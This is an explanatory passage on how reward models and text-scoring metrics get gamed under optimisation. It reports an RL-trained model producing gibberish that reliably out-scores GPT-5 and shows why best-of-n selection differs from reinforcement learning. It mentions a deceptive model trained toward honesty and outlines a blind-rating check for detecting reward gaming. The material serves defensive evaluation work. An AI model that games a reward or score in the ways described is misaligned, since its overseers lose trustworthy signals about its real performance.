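These translation models are small by current standards, but newer work shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a model learned to attack a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people will like an answer. A fixed scrambling of the vocabulary turned all of the attacker's output into gibberish. Before reinforcement learning, this gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 1.1 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so every time, with an average reward of 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5.

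A tester who tried only random gibberish would have concluded that the reward model was almost immune to gibberish. The result doesn't carry over directly to a log score on a hidden reference, because gibberish can't beat the best forecast on average there. But it shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks can be weak evidence that a score is hard to game.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training reward models on adversarial examples is a partial remedy. Language models trained with these reward models stayed closer to their original behaviour, and another language model, acting as judge, preferred them. Since such judges are also easy to manipulate, human ratings would have made the result more convincing.

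The optimisation test should match how the designer will use the score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes between training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt, and shows that where a scoring defect lies affects which behaviour each method favours. Suppose a model writes a high-scoring but worthless text once in a thousand attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs would select that text about 1.6 per cent of the time, and choosing from 1,000 would select it 63 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning could make the model write it almost always, so a score that is safe for choosing among a few drafts may be unsafe as a training reward.

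Xu and colleagues did not test GEM, TVD-MI and the statement-level metric against an optimiser. The nearest equivalent for a reference-prediction score is Qiu and colleagues' training run, which made a deceptive model more accurate. That result is encouraging, but they were trying to restore honesty, not searching for the worst text that would score well.

A designer can run such a search herself. She trains a model against the score for at least as long as she expects the real training to last, and regularly has people rate a random sample of its outputs without seeing the scores. If the score keeps rising after the ratings have levelled off or fallen, the model is probably gaming it. She can then read the highest-scoring texts, identify what they have in common, and add that change to her fixed perturbations before testing a revised score.
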